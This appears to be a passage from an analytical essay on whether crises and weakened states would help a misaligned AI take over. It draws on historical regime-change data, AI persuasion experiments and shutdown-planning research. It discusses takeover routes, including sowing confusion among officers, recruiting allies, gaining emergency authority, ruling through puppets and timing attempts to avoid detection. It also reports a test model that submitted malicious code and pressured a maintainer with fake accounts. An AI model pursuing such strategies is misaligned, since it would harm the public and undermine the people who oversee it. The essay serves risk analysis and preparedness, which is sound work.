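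Automated forces would collapse differently from human ones. A government can sometimes win back wavering soldiers with favorable news, as Russia's did in July 1917. But a thousand drones running the same software could all switch sides in the same second, and the government couldn't win them back that way.

On this route, a crisis would help an AI system mainly by making governments careless. Forethought expects governments to rush weapons into service under the threat of war, and leaders to deploy AI under emergency powers during pandemics, natural disasters and political unrest, with little oversight. The damage would therefore happen while the army was buying and installing the machines, and the takeover could come years later, when the country looked stable.

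In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that armies will get that far. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate and guard nearly all its equipment and keep it off the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Most of the drones that armies now call "AI-enabled" have human pilots, and crews still have to switch the drones on or load them onto catapults.

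The US military also changes slowly. Some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and it used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler accepts that an AI system might overcome any one of the obstacles to a takeover, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them.

This is a good argument against a robot coup in the next few years. It is less convincing about a long war, because armies can change quickly when they are losing soldiers. Ukraine had few attack drones in early 2022 and was making more than a million a year by 2024, although people still flew most of them.

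Steckler also points out that an AI system without an arsenal could try to build one, or persuade armed forces to stand down. Persuasion is much closer to how vanguards have won. The Bolsheviks needed Petrograd's garrison to stay in its barracks. An AI system that controlled a few hundred machines would likewise need millions of human soldiers to do nothing, so it would probably need some people on its side.

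### Recruiting human allies

Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay helped start this debate, discussed human allies in three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the first lecture, quoted at length in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and neither an ordinary person nor the US president could stop them.

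According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said in the second lecture that an AI system working against a company or a government could recruit people or set groups with conflicting goals against each other. If the government then tried to shut the system down, it could create confusion, so that people on the street would not know whether AI had caused the trouble, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI.

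Confusion among officers could be enough to stop a government from using force. An officer who is ordered to cut the power to a data centre, and then hears that the order is part of a coup, may decide to wait. If enough officers wait, the government can't act, even if none of them has joined the AI system or believes that it exists.

This would work much better in a weakened state. When two people claim to be president, each could benefit from a secret source of money, intelligence and convincing propaganda, and may not ask who is behind it. The AI system wouldn't have to create the division. Cortés similarly drew many of his native allies from cities that had hated the Aztecs long before he arrived, and those allies thought they were using him.

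An AI system could also find allies in foreign governments. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, from 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that it could offer technology and other advantages to countries that collaborated with it. A discussion of *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that an AI system would keep its takeover of a country secret and rule through human puppets, since nobody would openly welcome it.

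There is a little evidence that AI models will pressure people to achieve a goal. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Pressuring one programmer is also much easier than persuading a colonel to switch sides, because a colonel can consult colleagues and may be executed for choosing the wrong side.

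An AI system's allies are also a weakness, because any of them could talk, as villagers did about Uganda's rebels. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes work at the research organisation RAND on exploiting this by securing computers and machines so well that even a superintelligent system would have to rely on methods that often fail or attract attention, such as persuading people.

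### Being given authority in an emergency

A government might also hand over authority to an AI system. War creates pressure to let AI systems make decisions, and a pandemic or a long blackout could do the same if there were too few healthy, trained people to distribute food, assign hospital beds or restart the grid.

Christiano had described where this might lead in an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He imagined a world in which AI systems already ran factories and data centres, made most trades, and would do the fighting in a war. They would also do most of the work of catching other AI systems that misbehaved, because people could no longer follow what was going on. He thought that if all of those systems turned against people at once, they would probably succeed in taking over. He expected this to be true even in futures that went well, so the outcome would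 depend on whether the systems ever did turn. He also thought that people would probably have been fine if every AI system in use in 2023 had turned on them.

An AI system that received its authority from a government would inherit a working state, as Hitler did when he was appointed chancellor in 1933. His appointment is therefore the closest historical parallel, rather than Lenin's takeover in 1917. The most useful crisis for such a system would frighten the government badly without destroying much.

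Governments can withdraw emergency powers, but they are often slow to do so. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and wrote several of the powers into ordinary law before ending it two years later. Withdrawing authority from an AI system could be even harder if the people who used to do its work had moved to other jobs.

This route seems the most plausible because it requires the least of the AI system, which only has to be useful and look trustworthy until people depend on it. It doesn't have to defeat an army or keep a conspiracy secret. But governments would have to give it authority over important matters, and they can decide not to.

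### How a "state of vulnerability" differs from a weak state

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, say a society is in a "state of vulnerability" if its AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, access, authority and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers them.

Misalignment could set them off, and so could what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, meaning a fault in a system that isn't pursuing any unintended goal. For example, an AI system that ran a country's power grid could do enormous damage because it misread a sensor.

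They think society will probably end up in this state eventually, because AI systems are becoming more capable and giving them more to do brings profit and military advantage. They also think that society, once in this state, would very likely face a threat of losing control at some point. Solving the alignment problem would not be enough to prevent this, because malfunctions would still happen occasionally.

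A small risk adds up if it persists. If there were a 2 percent chance each year of a serious enough failure, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 64 percent. But that assumes the risk stays constant. If engineers halved it every year, the chance of ever having such a failure would stay below 4 percent. Stix and colleagues give no figures for the risk, so "highly unlikely" is a judgement about how much engineers will reduce it.

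A country can be weak without being in a state of vulnerability, and it can be vulnerable without being weak. Somalia had no working central government for most of the 1990s, but no AI system could have caused a loss of control there because there was almost nothing for it to control. A rich country with loyal soldiers and a working tax system could be extremely vulnerable if one company's AI ran its payments, its grid and its army's supplies. Control could be lost there without anyone overthrowing the government, and none of the standard measures of instability would show a problem.

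A government that gives AI systems wide access during an emergency might come out of it with its authority restored and its ministries working better than before, but far more vulnerable to those systems. This is relevant to the argument's focus on the "states that matter", because strong states have the most to hand over.

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where an AI system works, what it has access to, and what it has permission to do. For example, a system that drafts a power company's reports doesn't need a connection to the grid's controls. These limits would work against both misalignment and malfunction, and don't require anyone to know which is coming. But officials tend to suspend rules like these in an emergency.

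### Would a collapse hurt the AI system too?

An AI system needs electricity, chips and repairs, and it might lose access to them if it helped to bring down a state. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system outside human control would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. To operate worldwide, it would need all five, but it might survive in one region with only some of them.

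People do most of the work that keeps AI data centers running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. A finished model is easier to keep running, because the other machines can usually carry on when one fails. But failed parts still need replacing, and most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that rely on machines made in the Netherlands. If a war closed those factories, an AI system's stock of working chips would shrink every year.

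An AI system would gain nothing from ruling a country without electricity, which is a strong objection to the idea that it would benefit from general collapse. The objection is much weaker if the regime falls but the state survives. An AI system could also exploit a collapse in one country while running on computers in another.

The objection also assumes that the system would look after its long-term interests. A misaligned AI might care only about finishing a task, or might misjudge how much of the infrastructure would survive. Human groups have often made that mistake. After their revolution, the Bolsheviks nearly lost their cities to hunger, as Petrograd's population fell by more than half in three years.

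An AI system would probably need many people to keep working for it for some time after it took power. According to the discussion of robotic infrastructure, an AI system that controlled one country would be most exposed to attack from abroad while it was building the robots to replace those workers. It would have to keep the takeover quiet, pay wages and keep foreign governments calm, all of which are easier in a state that still functions.

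Researchers disagree about how long this dependence would last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil estimated that full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after it. He expects robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on Cortés, expects superintelligence in 2027. Their forecasts differ less than the dates suggest, because superintelligence could arrive years before there were enough robots to run a power station.

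An AI system also wouldn't need full automation, since it could survive without services such as hairdressing. It would need machines that could mine, manufacture, transport and repair whatever its data centres used. Cost may not be an obstacle for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. But building the robots still requires people today.

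Based on these estimates, I think there will probably be a period of between a couple of years and well over a decade in which AI systems could outthink people but could not yet operate without them. During that time, an AI system would have good reason to prefer a weakened government to a ruined country.

### Do crises matter only for systems of middling power?

A crisis might make no difference, because a weak AI system would fail to take over even during one and a strong enough system wouldn't need one. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that classic accounts of the danger rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, a system would face a more complicated choice about whether to try. *AI could defeat all of us combined* takes the classic view, arguing that AI could win against the combined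 forces of the whole world.

Some invented success rates show how much the objection gets right.

| AI system | Chance of success in calm | Chance of success in a crisis | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Middling | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| Strong | 90% | 95% | 5 |

The crisis makes by far the largest difference to the middling system. The weak system becomes ten times as likely to succeed but still nearly always fails. The strong system's chance of success rises by only five percentage points, but this halves people's chance of stopping it, from 10 percent to 5 percent.

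The weak systems could also matter if there were many of them. If there were a thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63 percent, compared with about 10 percent in calm conditions. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since people would tighten security after the first few, though they might do that more slowly during a war.

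A crisis could also change whether a system attempts a takeover at all. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, getting caught at 0, and continuing its normal work at 0.1. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10 percent. The weak system never tries and the strong one always does. The middling system behaves well in calm times and makes its attempt in a crisis, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would act in a crisis.

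However, the benefit of waiting depends on how long a system can wait. If a serious enough crisis has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 40 percent. A middling system that could wait that long would have about an 8 percent chance of taking over (0.4 × 0.2), compared with 1 percent if it tried now. But companies often replace their models within a year. A system with only one year would have a 5 percent chance of seeing a crisis and a 1 percent chance of taking over, so it would gain nothing by waiting unless its successors shared its goals.

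The importance of crises depends on how long AI systems stay in the middling range. According to Gibbs, Christiano described how AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. At the same 5 percent annual risk, the chance of a crisis in any three months would be only about 1 percent. If the middling stage lasted ten years, as it might on Erdil's view, the chance of a crisis during it would be about 40 percent. People who expect very fast progress therefore have less reason to worry about weakened states and more reason to worry about AI itself. However, fast progress could also make war and disruption more common.

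Christiano's views seem to have moved in that direction. His 2019 essay gave crises a large role, but the scenario he outlined in November 2026 doesn't need one, according to the summary in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026). In that scenario, a swarm of agents gains control of the AI company that built it and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government.

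Interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and said the risk of a takeover in that time was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In his first lecture, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. These are one expert's judgements, and no data set could confirm them. Erdil gives only about a 20 percent chance that an explosive acceleration in AI research will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Because informed people disagree this much, it would be unwise to plan only for the strong system or only for the middling one.

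### Could a government use the emergency to shut AI down?

Emergencies also give governments powers they don't have in normal times. A president who ordinarily could not legally close a data centre might be able to do it in a day during a national emergency, with most of the public in favour.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the trading pause that stopped the share crash of May 2010. An AI system that was deliberately resisting would adapt to a fixed response, so he proposes increasingly severe steps against it. The mildest are monitoring the system more closely and isolating particular machines. The next are splitting up or shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. As a last resort, a government would turn off electricity and factories, and accept catastrophic harm to its own people to prevent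 something worse.

Gruetzemacher warns that even after the system was stopped, it might have dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the power came back. The government would have to find and remove those copies before it could safely relax the measures, and hospitals and food suppliers would have to wait until then.

A weakened state would find it harder to shut down an AI system. Cutting the power to a country already short of food and medicine would kill more people than it would in a good year. If the government was already using AI to run its emergency response, shutting it down would make the emergency worse. And a leader whose authority is in dispute may order a shutdown that nobody carries out.

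Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. If a country had spare food, medicine and power, its leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown, and a system planning a takeover would be less sure of success. In the example above, preparation that cut the middling system's chance of success in a crisis from 20 to 9 percent would stop it from trying. Deterrence would not prevent a malfunction or stop a system that badly overestimated its chances.

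The best recent attempt to measure how ready governments are is small. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, such as containing a model that is already in use. They rated 13 of them against four groups of scenarios: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each capability, they asked whether the government could use it in time, whether it was necessary, how well it would work and what harm it might cause.

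Some of the loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, and none of these had a substitute. If a government had a 90 percent chance of managing each one, and those chances were independent, it would manage all 12 only 28 percent of the time. Mengesha and colleagues judged that in most cases a government could not do what was needed in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Existing institutions would help more with biological and cyber attacks than with loss of control.

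The researchers did the ratings themselves, and nobody rated any item more than twice, so they treat the results as tentative. The finding that some preparations help in nearly every scenario seems most likely to hold up. The ability to mobilise institutions quickly and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities they tried. This is useful because nobody knows which crisis will come. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government's plans failed to anticipate a disease that spread through people without symptoms.

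Some emergencies would therefore help a government more than others. If AI had obviously caused a sudden incident in a stable country, the government would probably end up stronger and the AI system weaker. In a long war or a disputed succession, officials would be tired and divided, and might not agree that AI was the problem. Christiano doubts that officials could act quickly enough even in good conditions. He said in his third lecture that "our brakes are not good enough" may already be true, and that developers should slow down now while they build the means to slow down later.

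Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. Shutting down a country's networks or power would take much longer to arrange, because it would require laws that specify who can give the order and operators who have agreed in advance to obey it.

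## Whether an AI system could cause the crisis itself

The fourth premise is that a power-seeking AI system too weak to take over a stable country could deliberately cause a crisis to destabilize it and make a takeover possible.

Whether a crisis counts as induced depends on who caused it and why. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused a fuel shortage, but they wanted a ransom and were not trying to weaken the government. The Bolsheviks wanted a crisis they could exploit in 1917, but the war had already created one. Someone who spreads rumours about a bank after its customers have started to queue outside is worsening a crisis rather than inducing one. An AI system that predicted a coup and offered its help to the likely winner would gain influence without causing the coup, although investigators might later struggle to tell whether it had.

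In most real cases, interference is only one cause of the crisis, so it helps to ask how likely the crisis was without it. Suppose a government has a 30 percent chance of falling this year, and a foreign plot raises that to 40 percent. If 100 governments were in this position, about 40 would fall. The plotters might well take credit for all 40, but the plots would be responsible for only about 10, since about 30 governments would have fallen anyway.

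No AI system has caused a political crisis, so the closest comparison is with governments that tried to bring down other governments. The intervening governments were also outsiders who usually wanted to stay hidden and had to work through local people with their own aims. But unlike an AI system, they had armies and could survive being caught.

### Germany and Lenin

Germany tried to start a revolution in Russia two years before one happened. In 1915 Alexander Helphand, a Russian-born socialist known as Parvus, offered the German Foreign Ministry a plan for mass strikes that would force Russia out of the First World War. The ministry gave him a million roubles, and he predicted that the revolution would begin in January 1916. Some workers in Petrograd went on strike that month, but the government was never in danger.

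Neither Germany nor Lenin had planned the Tsar's fall in early 1917. Lenin was living in Zurich, where he had told an audience in January that his generation might not live to see the coming revolution. Germany then let him and about thirty others cross its territory by train, and he reached Petrograd in April. Germany also sent money to the Bolsheviks, though historians still disagree about how much arrived and how much difference it made. In December 1917 the German foreign minister claimed that the money had allowed the party to build up its newspaper, but he was reporting to the emperor on his own ministry's work, so he had reason to exaggerate.

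Lenin's train probably mattered more than Germany's money. Before he arrived, the leading Bolsheviks in Petrograd were giving the Provisional Government conditional support. He persuaded the party to oppose it, and without him the party might not have tried to seize power in October. Germany may therefore have greatly affected who took advantage of the crisis, but its secret operations did little to cause it.

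The German army, by contrast, did cause much of the crisis. It inflicted millions of casualties on Russia and wore out the garrison regiments that had once protected the Tsar. But it did this openly, over two and a half years, and suffered enormous losses itself. An AI system trying to weaken a state in secret would be much more like Parvus than like the German army.

The operation also nearly failed in July, when the Provisional Government released its evidence that Lenin was a German agent. Germany benefited only briefly. The Bolsheviks made peace in March 1918 and gave up a huge area of land, but Germany lost the war eight months later. By then Soviet diplomats in Berlin were paying German revolutionaries, and the German government expelled the diplomats only days before it fell.

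### Guatemala, 1954

The United States came much closer to creating a crisis in Guatemala. President Jacobo Arbenz, elected in 1950, had taken unused land from large owners, including the American company United Fruit, to give to peasants. American officials feared that communists were gaining influence over him. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a secret operation by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), with a budget of about $3 million.

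On 18 June 1954 an exiled officer, Carlos Castillo Armas, crossed from Honduras into Guatemala with fewer than 500 men. They fought badly, and at Gualán about 30 government soldiers defeated a rebel force four times as large. A CIA radio station described a great rebel advance, and a few aircraft bombed and strafed targets without doing much damage. But President Jacobo Arbenz's senior officers refused to keep fighting and told him to step down. He resigned on 27 June, and Castillo Armas was in power within weeks.

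Landowners and the Catholic Church already opposed the land reform, and many officers disliked Arbenz's communist allies. But an uprising against him had failed in 1953, and little evidence suggests that his government would have fallen in the summer of 1954 without American help. This case is as strong a candidate for an induced crisis as any that is well documented.

The plot against Arbenz is still a poor model for an AI system, because his officers feared the United States, not Castillo Armas. They thought it would invade if they beat him. Arbenz's government had even published documents about the plot in January, which may have helped the plotters by confirming that the United States backed them. An AI system would have no such army behind it. If officers learned that an AI system was behind a revolt, they would have a reason to set aside their quarrels and shut it down.

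The longer-term results were terrible for Guatemala and mixed for the United States. A palace guard shot Castillo Armas dead in 1957. About 200,000 people died or disappeared in a civil war that lasted from 1960 to 1996. The CIA drew the wrong lesson from its success. In 1961 it landed about 1,400 exiles at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, where the army stayed loyal to Fidel Castro and defeated them in three days.

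### How often secret operations work

*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) uses declassified American records to list every attempt by the United States to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. The American-backed side took power in 25 of the 64 covert attempts (39 percent) and 4 of the 6 overt ones.

The covert success rate depended heavily on the method. Some operations used several methods, so the attempts in the table add up to more than 64.

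| Covert method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassinating a leader | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Supporting armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Supporting a democratic revolution | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Supporting a military coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |

The United States did best when it helped people who were already strong, such as generals with troops or parties that were ahead in the polls. In Poland, it began to support the Solidarity trade union only after Solidarity had more than nine million members. O'Rourke therefore doubts that American help decided the outcome in many of the successful cases. Armed dissidents, the group most like a vanguard, usually lost even with a superpower's help. Of their four successes, Guatemala and Nicaragua also involved other methods, and Afghanistan cost the United States more than $6.6 billion.

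Success also depended on the target's allies. Covert operations succeeded against 70 percent of American allies and 43 percent of non-aligned countries, but only 10 percent of Soviet allies. All the attempts inside the Soviet Union failed, including those backing separatists in Ukraine and the Baltic republics. This record suggests that covert operations would be less likely to succeed against the "states that matter", though the Soviet Union of the 1950s was also an unusually thorough police state.

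A country's instability had no clear effect on whether an operation succeeded. This seems to contradict the idea that weak states are easier to overthrow, but 64 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The United States also chose where to act, so it may have targeted stable countries mainly when it had some other advantage.

Secrecy was harder to keep than planners expected. In more than 70 percent of the listed operations, somebody publicly accused the United States at the time. The true rate of exposure could be lower, because the list leaves out operations that nobody discovered. Some accusations may also have been right by luck, especially since people blame the United States for most coups.

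O'Rourke attributes the failures partly to a trade-off between size and secrecy. An operation large enough to bring down a strong government is hard to hide. AI might ease this trade-off, since thousands of copies of a system could work together without the salaries, travel and gossip that give away human conspiracies. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that how American agencies planned together also strongly affected their results. If so, an AI system with better internal coordination might fail less often, but this would not help much where the local partner was too weak.

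### What happens after success or failure

Installing a new leader often failed to solve the problem that had led to the operation. If voters or generals had pushed the old leader to defy the United States, they pushed the new one too. A leader who did what Washington wanted looked like a puppet, and about half of the governments installed this way later fell to a coup, revolution, war or assassination.

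An AI system ruling through human allies would have the same difficulty. It could try to keep them dependent on its help, but in O'Rourke's cases dependent leaders struggled most to stay in power at home. The system would also have to hide their dependence, which the United States rarely managed to do.

In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book, Grauer points out that governments that survived a US attempt at regime change were considerably more likely to come into armed conflict with the United States in the next decade. Countries where the United States had intervened were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing.

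The reviewers found it puzzling that a supposedly rational government kept attempting operations with such poor odds. Rovner suggests that leaders may take more risks when they think they can deny responsibility. American leaders suffered little personally when the operations failed, and failure did not threaten the existence of the United States. But a developer that caught its AI system plotting against a government could delete the system, so a system that understood this would need much better odds than the CIA did.

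### Elections

Interfering in an election is cheaper than arming rebels, and contested elections have sometimes opened the way to revolutions. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. The United States made 81 of them. The attempts targeted about one in nine competitive national elections in that period, and 64 percent of the attempts were unknown to voters before election day.

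On average, the interference added about 3 percentage points to the favoured side's share of the vote, according to Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*. A swing of that size could have changed the winner in seven of the fourteen American presidential elections from 1960 to 2012. Open interference, such as a public threat to cut off aid, added about 3 points more than secret interference. In Levin's main model, secret interference added about 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

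These results might only mean that great powers tend to help parties that were already likely to win. Levin thinks this is unlikely because candidates who expect to win usually refuse foreign help, which could embarrass them later. He also compared elections that had interference with similar ones that didn't, and the average effect was slightly larger, at about 3.5 to 4 points. The effect of secret help was also statistically significant in that comparison. However, the method can only match elections on factors that researchers have measured, which don't include a party's private view of its chances.

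Foreign powers that interfered in elections nearly always needed a partner inside the country. Levin found that they could sometimes persuade existing parties to unite behind one candidate, but could not usually create a serious party where none existed. IERES's *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, a university's summary of Levin's later book, calls such interference an "inside job" and says it usually has no effect or backfires in the first competitive election after a dictatorship. Outsiders seem to do worse in those elections than in settled democracies, even though a country in transition looks like an easy target.

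### How persuasive AI is

AI has an advantage over the foreign agents in these studies because it can talk to millions of people individually. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested how much such conversations change people's minds. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

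The leading models of the time shifted people's views by about 9 to 12 points relative to a control group. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained, so a 10-point shift would shrink to about 4 points.

Giving a model personal information about its listener made it less than 1 point more persuasive, which lends little support to popular fears about targeted messages. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that increased their persuasiveness also tended to make their claims less accurate. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but special training could make the kind of small model that anyone can download as persuasive as a leading one.

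Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports experiments in which chatbots changed people's voting intentions during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, as well as change their opinions, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

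Across 15 combinations of model and method, changes in opinion were almost uncorrelated with increases in signing (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised signing the least of the eight methods, by 16 points. The most effective method for signing let the model choose from several techniques, and it raised signing by 24 points.

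The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but led to action mainly among people who already supported it. This effect on action is more relevant to a vanguard than a change of opinion would be. Petrograd's soldiers already thought the war was bad, and the Bolsheviks had to get them to stop obeying orders.

### From a signature to a mutiny

Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, whereas a soldier who deserts may be shot. The researchers note that the actions they tested required fairly little of participants, and that they paid them to take part. Outside a paid survey, the main problem may be getting anyone to talk to the AI system at all.

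If 5 percent of an army of 10,000 soldiers had such a conversation, and the effect were as large as in the better petition experiment, about 100 of those 500 soldiers would do something they otherwise wouldn't. If desertion were ten times as hard to encourage as signing, the number would be about 10, which the government would hardly notice.

Ten deserters could still matter if they set off a chain of desertions like the one in Granovetter's example, but a persuader could not tell in which army this would happen. And a conversation that made a soldier dislike the government more would not make him less afraid of deserting alone.

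Persuading a few well-placed people may matter more than reaching a large audience. In Guatemala, the outcome depended on a small number of senior officers, who acted because they feared an invasion. Existing experiments show that AI can influence politics, but no published experiment has tested whether an AI system could persuade officers to abandon a government.

### Romania's annulled election

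Romania's 2024 presidential election is the best-known recent case of online manipulation contributing to a political crisis. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put far behind, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Romanian intelligence reports described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, with thousands of accounts that had become active shortly before the vote, and suggested that a foreign state was involved. Russia denied interfering. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the second round.

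The court mentioned the improper use of digital technology and AI, but the public evidence was mainly about networks of accounts and paid promotion. It is also unclear how many votes the campaign won. Levin's average effect for secret interference is 2 or 3 points, and Georgescu's support rose by far more than that in a few weeks. Many Romanians were tired of the established parties, even without foreign interference. Romania's tax authority also found that one of those parties had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu, apparently by mistake.

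The manipulation was only one cause of the crisis. Much of the anger came from the court's decision to cancel a vote in which millions had taken part. A government that overreacts to interference can damage its own legitimacy more than the interference does, and a plotter might count on that overreaction.

Still, the Romanian state was never close to collapse. The army stayed in its barracks and the ministries kept working. Prosecutors later charged Georgescu with involvement in a plan to use armed men to stir up violence after the annulment. He denies the charge. Police had stopped several of the men on the road to Bucharest. Romania reran the election in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from running, and a pro-European candidate won.

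Romania is in the European Union and NATO, and it was not at war or in a deep economic slump. The same events could have ended differently in a country whose army was already divided, but they would again have worsened a crisis more than caused one.

### Stories about AI takeovers

There are no real cases of an AI system causing a crisis, so people who worry about this often write stories about how it might happen. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines a system that escapes its developer's control and helps start a war between the United States and China. The war keeps people busy while the system prepares to defeat them.

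A story like this can show how a series of events could fit together and help people look for places to interrupt it, but it can't show that the events are likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true, even though each step is probable. A sceptic would still be wrong to dismiss the result because one story is unlikely, since there may be many other routes to it, and their combined probability may be higher.

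*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also uses a fictional scenario for sudden loss of control and assigns no probabilities. Chin observes that writers on this danger rarely spell out the physical steps because they think a superintelligent system would find some way to win. As a historical parallel, the paper cites Chile's coup of September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende although his coalition had increased its share of the vote six months earlier. Chin suggests that an AI system might one day organise a similar coup remotely.

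Chile shows how quickly a government can lose control of its army, but it is a weak example of an induced crisis. The United States had worked against Allende for years, and O'Rourke counts Chile among the American successes. But Chile also had very high inflation, strikes and a bitterly divided congress. The officers who carried out the coup already commanded the troops, whereas an AI system would first have to find such officers.

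Evidence from real AI systems is much more limited. Language models have often escalated conflicts when researchers had them play national leaders, and AI agents broke into several organisations' computers in 2026. Neither finding shows a system trying to weaken a government in order to take power.

### Waiting or acting

An AI system seeking power would have to choose between causing a crisis and waiting for one. Waiting would be risky because its developers might discover its goals or replace it with a newer model before a crisis came.

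Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which useful crises arrive, and δ (delta) the rate at which developers detect or replace such a system. If both rates stay constant, the chance that a crisis comes first is

λ / (λ + δ).

A crisis arrives at rate λ and developers remove the system at rate δ, so the chance that a crisis comes first is λ/(λ + δ). If a crisis arrives once in 50 years on average, λ is 0.02 a year. If developers remove the system after a little over three years on average, δ is 0.3 a year. The chance that a crisis comes first is then 0.02/0.32, or about 6 percent.

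If the system could instead make a single attempt with a 10 percent chance of creating an opening, acting would look better than waiting. If nobody could trace the attempt, the system would lose nothing by trying, because it could go back to waiting after a failure. Its total chance of seeing an opening would then be about 16 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0625).

A real attempt might be discovered. Of the American operations, 70 percent led to public accusations, and a rough placeholder assumes that a failed attempt would expose an AI system equally often. Acting now would then be better than waiting only if the attempt had at least a 4.5 percent chance of creating an opening. Nobody knows whether an AI system could reach that figure. The United States achieved 11 percent with armed dissidents, but it had a large budget and chose where to try.

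This still assumes the system wants only power, but a shutdown would also deprive it of whatever it values in its ordinary work. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system and each year of ordinary work is worth *c*. Suppose also that an opening gives it a 20 percent chance of taking over, and that it is shut down if it tries and fails.

The table compares three systems under these assumptions. The figures for acting now include the chance that an attempt fails but nobody traces it to the system, which then carries on as before.

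| Value of a year's normal work (*c*) | Value of not causing a crisis | Value of trying to cause one now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.023 | Try to cause a crisis |
| 0.02 | 0.075 | 0.040 | Work normally, but exploit a crisis if one comes |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.123 | Work normally, even during a crisis |

A system that wanted to control as much of the world as possible would be in the top row, because a year of answering questions or writing software would be worth almost nothing to it compared with a takeover. A system with modest goals, such as finishing its tasks or having people approve of its work, could already get much of what it wanted through normal work. With these numbers, trying to cause a crisis is worthwhile only if a year of normal work is worth less to the system than about half a percent of a takeover.

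So a misaligned system would not necessarily be dangerous in this way, because it might achieve its goals more easily by cooperating.

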